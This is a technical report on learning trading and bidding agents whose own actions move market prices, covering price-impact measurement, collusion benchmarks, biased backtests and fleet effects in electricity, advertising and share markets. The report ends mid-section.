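# Learning agents whose own market actions move the prices they are rewarded on

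## How learning agents bid, schedule and trade, and why their rewards depend on their own actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and learns to choose actions that score well. In a market, the obvious reward is profit. Researchers have trained such agents to sell electricity from batteries, set prices in online shops and trade shares.

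Profit is a difficult reward to learn from because it depends on prices, which the agent's own actions partly determine. For example, a large battery that sells at six in the evening lowers the six o'clock price, and so reduces its reward for selling then. Rival sellers see the lower price and change their offers. If the owner later retrains the agent on recent prices, those prices already include the battery's effect. Software that forecasts prices and picks the best schedule against the forecast has the same problem, even if it uses no reinforcement learning.

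### One agent with one battery

One example of a learning agent is a grid battery that sells into a wholesale electricity market every five minutes. The *state* is the information the agent acts on, such as the energy stored, the time of day and perhaps a price forecast. The *action* is an offer to sell a certain number of megawatts at a certain price. The *reward* is the profit over those five minutes. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to increase total reward.

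Energy sold now cannot be sold later, so a good policy cannot simply take the largest immediate profit. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a dollar one hour away counts as 89 cents and a dollar six hours away as less than 50 cents. This discount is far too steep for a battery that charges at noon and should wait for the evening peak to sell.

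*Q-learning* is the reinforcement learning algorithm that appears most often in research on pricing agents. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there, so the "max" term is the agent's current estimate of the value of its best next action. The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the algorithm closes. Suppose the agent valued an offer at $300, earned $133 from it, and values its best next action at $190. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the new evidence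 is $133 + 0.99 × $190, or about $321, so the estimate rises from $300 to about $302.

An agent that always picks its highest-rated action may never find a better one, so it also needs *exploration*, such as taking a random action on a small share of steps. Exploration is hard for sellers because a seller who sets a price sees the profit from that price but learns nothing directly about other prices (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). Exploring in a live market also costs real money and moves prices for everybody else, so developers have good reason to train in a simulator first. The simulator then needs a rule for setting the price.

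The Q-learning update treats the reward and the next state as draws from a distribution that stays fixed for each state and action. A price that responds to the agent's own offers can still fit this assumption. If selling 20 megawatts always lowers the price by $40, the rewards for selling 20 megawatts include the effect of that price drop, and the agent can learn it. Learning tends to go wrong when the simulator replays recorded prices, which leaves out the price drop, or when rivals change their behaviour while the agent learns. Bichler and colleagues treat rivals as the main difference between ordinary online learning, where an agent faces an independent random process, and learning in a game, where each player's action changes what the others are trying to maximise.

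### How a price forms in the three markets

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes the rules of Australia's National Electricity Market, which runs a *uniform-price auction* in each region every five minutes. The market operator accepts the cheapest feasible set of offers that meets demand, and the last offer needed, called the marginal offer, sets the price for every seller. Each participant spreads its capacity over up to ten price bands, while a battery gets ten for charging and ten for discharging. Participants must submit their band prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before and cannot change them afterwards, but they can move megawatts between bands until shortly before the auction clears. This revision, called a *rebid*, is the main action a bidding program can still take during the day.

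An invented example shows how a battery's offer affects its reward. Demand is 100 megawatts. Wind farms offer 60 megawatts at $0 per megawatt-hour, one gas plant offers 25 at $80, and another offers 40 at $120. If the battery is idle, meeting demand requires the more expensive gas plant, and the price is $120. The battery can offer up to 20 megawatts at a price near zero.

| Battery's offer | Clearing price per MWh | Battery's actual revenue over five minutes | Revenue if a simulator replays the $120 price |
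|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| 14 MW | $120 | $140 | $140 |
| 20 MW | $80 | $133 | $200 |

When the battery sells 20 megawatts, it displaces the more expensive gas plant and the price falls by a third. An agent trained on the replayed price would sell all 20 megawatts and expect to earn $200. An agent trained in the actual market would hold back six megawatts, earn slightly more than the first agent actually would, and have half a megawatt-hour left in storage.

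*Advertising auctions* run whenever a page or a search query has space to fill. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how an advertiser sets a goal and limits, such as a daily budget, and software called an *autobidder* uses them to calculate and submit a bid for each query. For an advertiser who wants the largest surplus of value over payment within a budget, the bid in a truthful auction is v / (1 + μ), where v is a machine-learning estimate of the impression's value and μ is a number that the software raises when spending is too fast and lowers when it is too slow. A target for return on spend changes the formula, but the bid is still an estimated value times a multiplier that the software keeps adjusting.

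In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, so raising a winning bid doesn't change the price. With bids of $3, $2 and $1.50, the winner pays $2, and would still pay $2 if it raised its bid to $4. In a first-price auction, the winner pays exactly what it bid. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Google moved its ad exchange to this format in 2019 and that Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020. Even under second-price rules, an autobidder's actions can affect its own later auctions through rivals' budgets. If the runner-up in the example raises its bid to $2.50, the winner pays more and its budget drains faster. The winner's software then raises μ and bids lower, so the runner-up faces a lower competing bid in the next auction.

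A stock exchange usually keeps a *limit order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that the exchange processes each order the instant it arrives, with priority by price and then by time. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at $10.00, 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.03. A trader who buys 400 at once takes the two cheapest lots and part of the third, paying $10.0125 per share on average. The best price for the next buyer is then $10.03.

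An order can also move the price because of what it may reveal. Market makers, firms that post standing offers to buy and sell and earn the gap between the two prices, lose money to anyone who knows more than they do. In Albert Kyle's classic 1985 model, which Aldridge summarises, the market maker sets prices from the total flow of orders because informed traders hide among the rest. Heavy buying raises the price in the model even if the buyer knows nothing. Price impact, the change in price caused by a participant's own trade or bid, therefore has a mechanical part and a part that depends on what other traders infer.

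### Price makers and the competitive benchmark

A *price taker* is a participant that a model treats as too small to change the market price. A *price maker* is one whose own orders or bids change the price it pays or receives. The same asset can be both on the same day. A battery that offers a few megawatts at 3 a.m., when plenty of other capacity is available at similar prices, is roughly a price taker. In the evening peak, when battery capacity is near the margin, it may be a price maker. When Eschenbaum re-ran Australian auctions with a single battery's offers changed, the regional price moved by a median of $1.28 per megawatt-hour.

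Being a price maker is legal and common, so judging whether prices are too high requires a standard. Researchers in this field usually use the *competitive benchmark*, which is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its own action alone. Prices or profits above this benchmark are *supra-competitive*. The *monopoly price* is the price a single owner of all the firms would set to maximise their combined profit.

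For example, two firms with no costs sell similar products, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If both charge $4, each earns $32 and neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so $4 is the competitive benchmark. If both charge $6, the monopoly price, each earns $36. But a firm that cuts its price to $4.50 while its rival stays at $6 earns $40.50, so in a single round each firm has a reason to undercut the monopoly price.

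Repeated play can keep both firms at $6. If each firm expects its rival to answer any price cut by returning to $4 for good, cutting earns an extra $4.50 once and loses $4 in every later round. Staying at $6 is then more profitable whenever the discount factor is above about 0.53. This is *tacit collusion*, coordination that raises profits at customers' expense without any agreement or communication. In the OECD definition that Bichler and colleagues quote, each participant independently chooses its own profit-maximising strategy, and the arrangement lasts because competitors recognise that they depend on one another. They also cite the Folk Theorem, the general result behind this example, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game.

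The competitive benchmark can be higher than cost. In the example, cost is zero and the benchmark is $4, because the products differ and each firm has some power over its own customers. A battery that holds back six megawatts purely for its own profit may be exactly at its competitive benchmark, even though customers pay more than they would if it behaved as a price taker. An agent found not to collude may therefore still distort prices. The cause of a price above the benchmark also can't be inferred from the price alone. Bichler and colleagues define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as learning algorithms reaching prices away from the one-shot equilibrium without being programmed to do so. Aldridge, drawing on work with simulated speculators, separates profits that rest on the threat of punishment from profits that arise because the learners share the same biases. A regulator would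 probably want to treat these differently.

### Three loops from action back to reward

In the *own-impact loop*, which is the fastest, the agent's trade moves the price at which that same trade, or the rest of a larger order, goes through. For example, the 20-megawatt offer brought its own price down to $80 without anyone having to react.

In the *rival loop*, other participants adapt to the agent and change what its actions earn. This can take months, as when a competitor redesigns its strategy, but in electricity markets it can take minutes. The Australian market operator publishes short-term price forecasts computed from the bids participants have already lodged. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) reports in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that automated bidding tools typically base their decisions on this five-minute data.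 One battery's rebid can therefore change the forecast and prompt another battery's software to rebid.

The *retraining loop* repeats with each software update. The agent's owner fits it to recent data, deploys it, and fits it again to the data it produced, which researchers call repeated retraining. For example, a fleet of batteries might learn to sell at six o'clock, which flattens the price peak at that hour. The next round of data shows no peak at six and a higher price at eight, so the retrained fleet moves to eight and the peak at six returns, even though each version fit the data it was trained on. Whether the cycle settles down depends on how strongly prices respond to the agent's actions and how far the policy moves with each update.

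Separating the loops is useful in practice because they require different evidence. A developer can estimate an agent's own impact on prices from an auction model or past trades while holding everyone else's bids fixed. That estimate is little help in predicting how rivals will behave a month after deployment, and a simulation with adaptive rivals may still omit the effects of the owner retraining the agent.

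### What can go wrong

The mildest failure is a *misreported reward*, which scores success wrongly, as when the replay credited $200 but the market paid $133. It hurts the agent's owner, because the agent performs worse in use than in testing.

In *distortion*, the reward is accurate and the agent does earn more, but at other people's expense, by pushing prices away from where they would otherwise be or by weakening competition. In the battery example, holding back six megawatts raises the owner's revenue by about $7 and the total bill for those five minutes by about $333. Correcting a misreported reward can lead to distortion. The agent with the naive simulator sold everything and lowered the price, while the agent with the accurate one learned to withhold. Better modelling of price impact is good engineering, but it also gives the agent the information it needs to exploit that impact.

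Traders can distort a market without using learning agents and without moving a price directly. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), from the European Union's agency for energy regulators, describes Spanish decisions of 2024 against three electricity traders whose bots sent large numbers of orders to the intraday exchange. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine. According to the Spanish authority, the traders aimed to load the exchange's computers while they formed the order queue, so that their real orders would be first in line when new capacity on the French border opened up. The decisions were subject to appeal. A profit-seeking learning agent with access to the same exchange could in principle discover the same tactic, because its reward would reflect only the extra profit.

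*Instability* is a failure of the whole market. Prices swing, or demand jumps from one hour to another, because many programs react to the same signal or to one another. This can happen even if no agent has a faulty reward or earns anything improperly. A familiar example from share trading is the Flash Crash of May 2010. Aldridge reports that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but amplified it as willing buyers and sellers disappeared.

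### How much of this software actually learns

Automation is everywhere in these markets. Reinforcement learning is much harder to find, and many published figures do not distinguish the two.

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) defines auto-bidding as the use of any algorithm with pre-defined instructions that determines at least one parameter of a bid with little or no human involvement. By that definition, auto-bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable generators. Modo Energy (2025), an industry analysis firm, reported that daily energy bids rose from 5,000 in 2021 to 30,000 in 2025. It also found that rebidding more often did not earn more, and that revenue depended on accurate forecasts.

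That fits what suppliers say about their products. Fluence (2026), whose Mosaic system is one of the most common in the market, told the regulator that the system uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimises bids within market rules, physical limits and the owner's settings. Tesla (2026) similarly says that its Autobidder re-optimises when price forecasts shift, within thresholds that operators choose. Both companies were arguing against extra obligations for automated bidders, so their claims should be treated with some caution. They are probably right about the basic architecture, since Eschenbaum gives much the same account from public documents. The sources agree less about how much control people have over the bidding. Fluence says that human traders stand behind every bid and often steer the software on volatile days. Eschenbaum thinks that owners rarely override it because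 the calculation is so complicated, but infers this rather than counting overrides.

Fluence goes further and calls methods such as reinforcement learning impractical for batteries, arguing that they cannot reliably enforce physical limits and warranty terms. This seems too strong, because a developer can pass a learned offer through a separate check that blocks anything the battery cannot deliver. In *Algorithmic trading of real-time electricity with machine learning*, Natarajan Ganesh and Bunn (2024) trained Q-learning agents with neural networks for a battery, a gas generator and a trader with no physical plant, although in an experimental setting. The AEMC, which writes the Australian market's rules, expects bidding algorithms to use more machine learning over time.

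A forecast-and-optimise system is subject to all three loops even without reinforcement learning. If the optimiser takes the forecast price as given, it treats the battery as a price taker, however large the battery is. If the forecaster trains on recent prices, each refit lets the battery's past behaviour influence its next schedule.

Analyses cited by ACER found a similar pattern on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, where automated systems accounted for 44 percent of traded volume in 2020 and 70 percent in 2024. The legal definition of algorithmic trading used in such discussions includes even programs that only split a large order into smaller ones. Official registers are not yet a reliable measure of its use. Only 671 of 21,169 registered participants, about 3 percent, had declared that they trade algorithmically, while ACER's surveillance staff observe extensive use. A 2024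 market study by the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, found algorithms ranging from simple rules to advanced machine learning.

Advertising is probably the market where agents come closest to learning routinely while they bid. In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues, all at Google, reported strong adoption of autobidding. The software estimates values with machine learning and its multipliers from past data, then keeps correcting the multipliers through control loops as money is spent. It therefore learns from the results of its own bids, but only in a narrow sense, because it adjusts a few multipliers rather than searching freely over strategies.

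In financial markets, the best evidence comes from supervisors. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) found in 2023 that proprietary traders in Amsterdam mainly used machine learning to continuously predict the price of a future or a share. By April 2026, the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* described AI as reshaping work before, during and after a trade, though the AFM called the study exploratory. LiquidityFinder, a trade website and not a strong source, reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. Aldridge sees a wider shift from programs that execute human decisions to agents that make the decisions, first with reinforcement learning and now with large language models.

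Most experiments on collusion between algorithms use Q-learning, although Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that it is widespread in commercial pricing. These experiments are evidence of what learning agents can do under stated conditions, but a poor guide to how often collusion already happens.

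## Measuring how far an agent moves its own price

To check whether an agent is a price taker, a developer has to compare the actual price with what the price would have been if the agent had traded less. Nobody observes the second price, so researchers in each market have developed their own ways to estimate it.

### Residual demand in electricity

In an electricity auction, the estimate starts from a seller's *residual demand* curve, which is total demand minus what all other participants offer at each price. The curve shows how much the seller can sell at each price, and its slope shows how much the price falls for each extra megawatt sold. A seller with a nearly flat curve is a price taker.

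*Measuring Unilateral Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets* applies this idea to California's real-time market in the summers of 1998 to 2000. It uses actual bids to rebuild the residual demand curve that each of the five largest suppliers faced in each hour, and takes the inverse of the curve's elasticity at the clearing price. An inverse elasticity of 0.2 means that a supplier raises the price by about 0.2 percent by selling 1 percent less. If the supplier sells all its output at that price, its most profitable markup over marginal cost is 20 percent of the price. The measure describes what a supplier could gain, so a high value does not prove that the supplier raised prices.

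Real offers come in steps, so the slope is hard to define. In the auction from the previous section, the battery could sell almost 15 megawatts without changing the price, and then the price suddenly dropped by $40. Analysts therefore average over a shift large enough to cross several steps. *Trading Electrons* (2026), a study of a US day-ahead market, uses shifts of 1,000 megawatt-hours. In its 2015–2019 data, adding that much demand raised summer-peak prices by an average of $34.64 per megawatt-hour, or about 3.5 cents for each megawatt-hour added. The sell-side slope in winter peak hours was more than three times as steep, at about $115 per 1,000 megawatt-hours, and it rose to about $131 in 2022–2025. A single slope for the whole year would therefore be badly wrong in many hours, and even a seasonal slope needs updating.

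Where prices differ by location, a supplier can also profit by affecting which transmission lines fill up, so a single curve isn't enough. *Measuring the Ability to Exercise Unilateral Market Power in Locational-Pricing Markets*, which studies Italy, replaces the curve with a surface that covers several locations.

### A battery that ignores its own effect

Suppose a battery buys in a cheap hour and sells in an expensive one. The gap between the two prices is €60 per megawatt-hour before it trades. Each megawatt it trades narrows the gap by €0.20, because buying raises the low price and selling lowers the high one. The battery trades q megawatts for one hour, and wear costs 0.2q² euros. Ignoring energy losses, its profit is

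$$(60 - 0.2q)\,q - 0.2q^2 = 60q - 0.4q^2$$

A price-taking plan ignores the 0.2q by which trading q megawatts narrows the €60 price gap. It adds megawatts until the wear from the next one would cost €60, which happens at 150 megawatts, for a predicted profit of €4,500. But trading 150 megawatts cuts the gap to €30, so revenue and wear are both €4,500 and the battery makes no profit. The best plan trades 75 megawatts and makes a profit of €2,250.

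| Slope the planner assumes | Trade | Actual price gap | Wear | Profit in a replay of the €60 gap | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (price taker) | 150 MW | €30 | €4,500 | €4,500 | €0 |
| 0.1 | 100 MW | €40 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 75 MW | €45 | €1,125 | €3,375 | €2,250 |
| 0.4 | 50 MW | €50 | €500 | €2,500 | €2,000 |

A rough estimate of price impact can preserve most of the profit. A planner that estimates the slope at half or twice its true value loses only 11 percent of the best possible profit, while one that assumes the slope is zero loses all of it.

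A *backtest*, which runs a strategy on historical data, hides the error because the recorded gap stays at €60 whatever the battery does, so the worst of the four plans ranks first. More data doesn't help, because every recorded day has the same flaw. Neither does holding back some of the data for testing. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Bidding Framework with High-dimensional Bids in Power Markets*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a battery bidder on older prices from PJM, a large US market, and tested it on more recent ones. They reported 15.4 percent more arbitrage profit than reinforcement learning methods with simpler bids. Testing on later prices helps detect whether the bidder has memorised the training prices, but neither set of prices includes any response to the battery. The result is believable for a battery too small to move PJM's prices, but it is little evidence of how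 a large one would perform.

Retraining on prices that already include the battery's past effect creates a further problem, which the next section takes up.

### Price impact in share trading

The simplest measure for shares is *Kyle's lambda*, the change in price per unit of net buying. In Kyle's model, the market maker moves the price in proportion to the total order flow. With a single round of trading, the slope is

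$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

where σ_v is the uncertainty about the share's value and σ_u is the typical size of uninformed trading. Impact is large when an insider might know a lot and small when there are many other orders to hide among.

Researchers estimate lambda by regressing price changes on signed order flow, which is buying minus selling. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) does this for each firm and month. It has no direct record of who started each trade, so it counts a whole day's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. This builds a positive relationship between flow and price into the data. The estimate may still help to rank shares by how hard they are to trade, but it is a poor basis for pricing an agent's own orders. The study also computes the *Amihud ratio*, the average absolute daily return per dollar traded. When it used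 the two measures to predict next month's returns in a regression with an intercept, lambda had a significant negative coefficient and the Amihud ratio an insignificant positive one, so the measures are not interchangeable.

Kyle's model has no decay, as *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) points out. The *Almgren–Chriss model* adds some by splitting impact in two. Temporary impact is the extra cost of trading quickly and affects only the current trade, while permanent impact stays in the price. For a seller who sells x_t shares in period t, the version in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) amounts to

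$$p_{t+1} = p_t - g\,x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad p_t^{\text{received}} = p_t - s - h\,x_t$$

Here g is permanent impact per share, h is temporary impact per share for a fixed trading period, and s is half the gap between the best buying and selling prices. For example, suppose selling 1,000 shares has a permanent impact of 1 cent and a temporary impact of 2 cents, and s is half a cent. Selling 10,000 shares at once costs 20.5 cents a share, or $2,050. Selling them in ten equal lots costs 2.5 cents a share plus an average of 4.5 cents from the permanent impact of earlier lots, or $700 in total. Selling more slowly increases the risk that the price moves for other reasons, so the model's optimal schedule minimises expected cost plus a penalty for its variance.

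Permanent impact has to be proportional to order size in this model. Otherwise, a trader could profit from a round trip just by moving the price. The later section on distortion covers this problem.

### The square-root law

Large traders usually split a big order, called a *metaorder*, into many small ones. Measurements of whole metaorders give a curve that rises more and more slowly:

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

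I is the average price move by the end of the metaorder, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the day's total volume, and Y is a constant that analysts fit to data. With σ at 2 percent and Y at 0.5, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.1 percent. An order four times as large moves it by only twice as much.

Sato and Kanazawa ran the strongest test in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. They fitted the exponent separately for 2,299 combinations of share and period and found an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. On simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5, their method gave the same average and nearly the same spread, so the small gap from 0.5 is probably a bias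 of the method. Across 1,293 active traders, the average exponent was 0.493.

Y is much less settled than the exponent. On Sato and Kanazawa's scale, the constant averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.50 across traders. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares and found that a square root fitted clearly better than a straight line or a logarithm. Correcting for bias lowered the constant from 0.69 to 0.34. The study covers only one share and is the work of one independent researcher, but it suggests that a developer should fit Y to the relevant market instead of copying a published value.

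Vasaikar had to reconstruct metaorders from anonymous trades, as most developers would. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) tests this kind of reconstruction in a simulated market, where the true metaorders are known. The reconstructed orders gave a realistic impact curve when the rule for grouping trades was well chosen, though errors were larger for short orders.

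*The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, finds that impact does not depend on how long the metaorder takes, which is perhaps the strangest feature of the square-root law. This finding contradicts simple models in which the effect of each trade fades at a set rate. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) calculate that in such models a trader who executes the same order ten times faster should move the price about 3.2 times as far, which would be obvious in the data. Bonart's alternative is that the market adapts to each participant's regular flow of orders. On one reading, this implies that an isolated order, long after the trader's last one, should not follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues, who work at the investment firm CFM, say that their firm's data do not seem to support this, although they plan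 to look again. They favour an explanation based on traded volumes. The formula describes orders up to about a tenth of daily volume well, but until its cause is agreed, it is hard to know how it would change for an agent that trades unusually.

The square-root law and Kyle's straight line can both hold because the square-root law describes the average effect of a single large order, and Kyle's line describes the response to everybody's net buying. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) treats reconciling them as an open question. The choice between them matters when a developer estimates a small order's effect from a large one's. If an order for 4 percent of daily volume moves the price by 0.2 percent, a straight line predicts that an order a hundredth of that size moves it by 0.002 percent, while the square-root law predicts 0.02 percent.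 Sato and Kanazawa expect the response to become linear for small enough orders, but the price-taker assumption is still harder to defend in stock markets than a linear model suggests.

### A bidder's effect on advertising prices

In advertising auctions, the winner's own bid sets the price it pays under first-price rules but not under second-price rules. This second-price property does not hold in markets where both buyers and sellers submit bids because, as Aldridge explains, each trader's bid affects the price that trader faces.

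For an autobidder, the effect on rivals' budgets is probably the more useful measure. A developer with access to all bids can rerun a day of logged auctions with the agent's bids changed and record how much more or less each rival spends. Suppose the agent finishes second to the same rival in 10,000 second-price auctions, and raising its bid by 50 cents in each doesn't change who wins. The rival pays $5,000 more. If that is a quarter of its $20,000 daily budget, its software will bid differently for the rest of the day.

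### Four ways to repair a backtest

The simplest correction is an *impact function*, which adjusts each recorded price for the agent's own trade. In *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that historical prices alone cannot show how a battery that moves prices would have fared. They subtract a linear or cubic function of the battery's output from New York prices, but they assume the function's slope instead of estimating it. With their linear function, a half-megawatt battery at full power moves the price by $5 per megawatt-hour, whereas the slopes in *Trading Electrons*, for a different market, would imply two to seven cents. The experiment shows that their training method can handle price impact, but not how much a battery of that size would earn.

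Even a rough impact function can change what an agent learns. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained five algorithms on NASDAQ 100 shares, first with a flat fee of 0.1 percent and then with Almgren–Chriss costs, which grow with order size. With default settings, TD3 turned over 19 percent of its portfolio a day under the flat fee and 1 percent under Almgren–Chriss costs. Its daily trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000, while its total return fell only from 22 to 18 percent. The ranking of algorithms also changed. After tuning, PPO had the highest return under the flat fee, at 34 percent, while TD3 returned 24 percent. Under Almgren–Chriss costs, PPO returned 25 percent and TD3 returned 30 percent. The researchers scored each agent under the cost model it had trained with, so these figures mix changes in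 behaviour with changes in scoring, but they do show that a flat-fee backtest can favour the wrong algorithm.

*Reclearing* runs the auction again with the agent's bid changed and all other bids unchanged. It captures steps and steep hours that a single slope misses. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) uses a version of this before the auction. It forecasts each hour's supply curve, fixes demand, and shifts the quantity by the amount the battery buys or sells to find the price with and without the battery's trade. *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) builds hourly residual demand curves into the battery's scheduling problem, so the optimiser chooses both a step on the curve and a quantity.

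Agents that learn by following gradients struggle with a stepped curve, because a small change in quantity usually leaves the price unchanged, but at a step the price jumps. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stepped curve with a smooth approximation, which gives the learner a usable gradient but is somewhat less accurate. Reclearing also leaves out the rival loop, which is a larger limitation.

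A *reactive simulator* is meant to include both. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulator which ignores its user's orders overstates profits and understates risk. It builds on a model in which the rates of new orders and cancellations depend on the current queues, so an agent that empties a queue changes those rates. Some replays include part of the effect. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) lets its agent use up recorded offers, which captures the direct cost of a large trade, but the recorded traders do not respond.

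Simulators that look realistic can still get the price response to an agent's trades wrong. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five neural networks that generate streams of exchange messages for five NASDAQ shares. They inserted metaorders of 100 small trades, then repeated each test with those trades hidden from the network, to separate its learned reaction from the mechanics of the order book. Every network reacted, although none had been trained to. But the impact exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5, and for AMD shares the impact was four to seventeen times too large. Prices showed no credible recovery afterwards, while in real markets impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration. Networks that imitated ordinary order flow better did not reliably have more realistic impact. An agent trained in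 such a simulator would probably trade too little, and it couldn't learn how long to wait for prices to recover.

*Small live experiments* avoid the need for a model of the market. A trader randomly varies the size or timing of real orders and compares the resulting prices. Price noise can hide the effect, so the trader needs many orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues use 9σ²/P² runs in each direction to detect an impact P against price noise σ. Applied to real trading, this formula would require 3,600 day-long orders each way to detect an impact of 0.1 percent in a share with daily volatility of 2 percent. Orders completed in half an hour face much less noise, so about 280 each way would be enough. In electricity, where many operators publish bids afterwards, reclearing is usually cheaper, and a live test is more useful as a check on it. Small orders are also a poor guide to the impact of large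 ones if the offer curve becomes much steeper just beyond the tested range.

### One agent and a fleet

All four repairs can produce a reassuring result for one agent and still miss the effect of many agents doing the same thing. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *PowerMarketJax*, a set of five simulated electricity markets for testing learning agents. One market has 1,200 households, based on Belgian meter data, each with solar panels and an 11-kilowatt-hour battery. The households trade with one another every 15 minutes at a price between the €73 per megawatt-hour that the grid pays for exports and the €333.40 it charges for supply.

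In the experiment, a growing number of households followed the same fixed schedule, charging their batteries from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharging them from 18:00 to 22:00, while the rest left theirs idle. A household following the schedule alone gained €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as others joined, because they raised the midday price and lowered the evening one. It turned into a loss at 210 to 240 participants, or 17.5% to 20% of the community's 1,200 households. When all 1,200 took part, each lost €1.25 a day. The idle households benefited from these price changes, gaining €0.57 a day each when 600 others were trading.

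This test used a fixed schedule, so it does not show that learning agents would all trade in the same hours. In the same market, with one algorithm, only some households learned to trade this way when each had its own neural network, and none did when they all shared one. The break-even number also depends on the assumed batteries and tariffs. Even so, a backtest of one household would have shown the €1.13 gain no matter how many neighbours had bought the same software.

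Other evidence supports this. In *Modeling Stochastic Multi-Agent Interaction in Intraday Battery Energy Storage Dispatch* (2026), eight identical operators in a simulated market based on California flatten the evening peak until the average price is almost constant from 18:00 to midnight. *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) studies the market that Great Britain's grid operator uses to balance supply and demand. It concludes that no single battery can influence the price, but that batteries together now routinely help set it. By 2025 their offers were about £9 to £10 per megawatt-hour better than the next alternative. The conclusion about single batteries is based on how rarely any one of them sets the price. This is weaker evidence than reclearing because, as the paper acknowledges, a battery that withholds capacity would set the price less often.

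### Deciding when the price-taker assumption is safe

For a battery with costs like those in the example, the size of the error depends only on m, the fraction by which the price-taking plan would narrow the price gap. The plan earns 1 − 2m of the profit that the backtest predicts and 1 − 4m² of the profit that the best plan would earn. At m = 0.05, the owner earns 10 percent less than predicted but only 1 percent less than was possible. At m = 0.1, the owner earns 20 percent less than predicted and 4 percent less than was possible. In the example, m was 0.5, so the plan earned no profit.

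A developer can use this in the following procedure. The 5 percent limit is a judgement, not an industry standard.

1. Take the largest trades that the price-taking policy plans, in the hours when it plans them. An average over the year would hide the evening peaks.
2. Estimate the price with and without each trade, preferably by reclearing, or else with a slope or square-root curve fitted to similar hours. Try somewhat larger trades too, in case there is a cliff nearby.
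3. Divide the price change by the profit margin per unit before wear, which for a battery is the price gap. If the result stays below 5 percent even with the estimated impact doubled, the assumption is reasonably safe for one agent. In share trading, compare the average impact cost with the expected gain per trade.
4. Above that limit, add the impact to the simulator and train again. If the policy barely changes, the old one may still be usable, but its profit forecast is not. A battery limited to 50 megawatts in the example would trade 50 under either assumption, yet earn €2,000 instead of the predicted €2,500.
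5. For a fleet, repeat the test with the combined trade of every unit that runs the same policy, or a similar one trained on the same data. Then increase the number of units, as Pan and colleagues did, until the strategy stops paying. The assumption is safe only if the number expected in use is well below that point.
6. After deployment, compare actual prices with the predicted ones and repeat the test when the fleet grows or the slope changes.

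The fifth step can reverse the answer. For example, ten smaller batteries could replace the 150-megawatt one, each with wear costs of 2q² when it trades q megawatts. As a price taker, each plans to trade 15 megawatts, which narrows the gap by €3, or 5 percent. A battery tested alone earns €405 out of a possible €409. When all ten run the policy, they trade 150 megawatts together and each earns nothing.

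Fixing this requires care if the ten batteries have different owners. If each battery maximises its own profit, taking the others' trades into account, each ends up trading about 9.7 megawatts and earning €206. If the developer trains all ten to maximise their combined profit, each trades 7.5 megawatts and earns €225. The second policy scores better in a simulator, but it does so by making competitors withhold capacity together.

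## Choosing what to train for when prices respond to the policy

The price-taking plan in the previous section traded 150 megawatts and earned nothing, because it was based on a €60 price gap that its own trading cut to €30. The owner would probably refit the plan to the new gap, and again when the gap changed. Researchers in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change the data they are about, have worked out when this kind of repeated retraining settles on one policy, and have shown that this policy may not be the one that earns the most.

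### Retraining the battery

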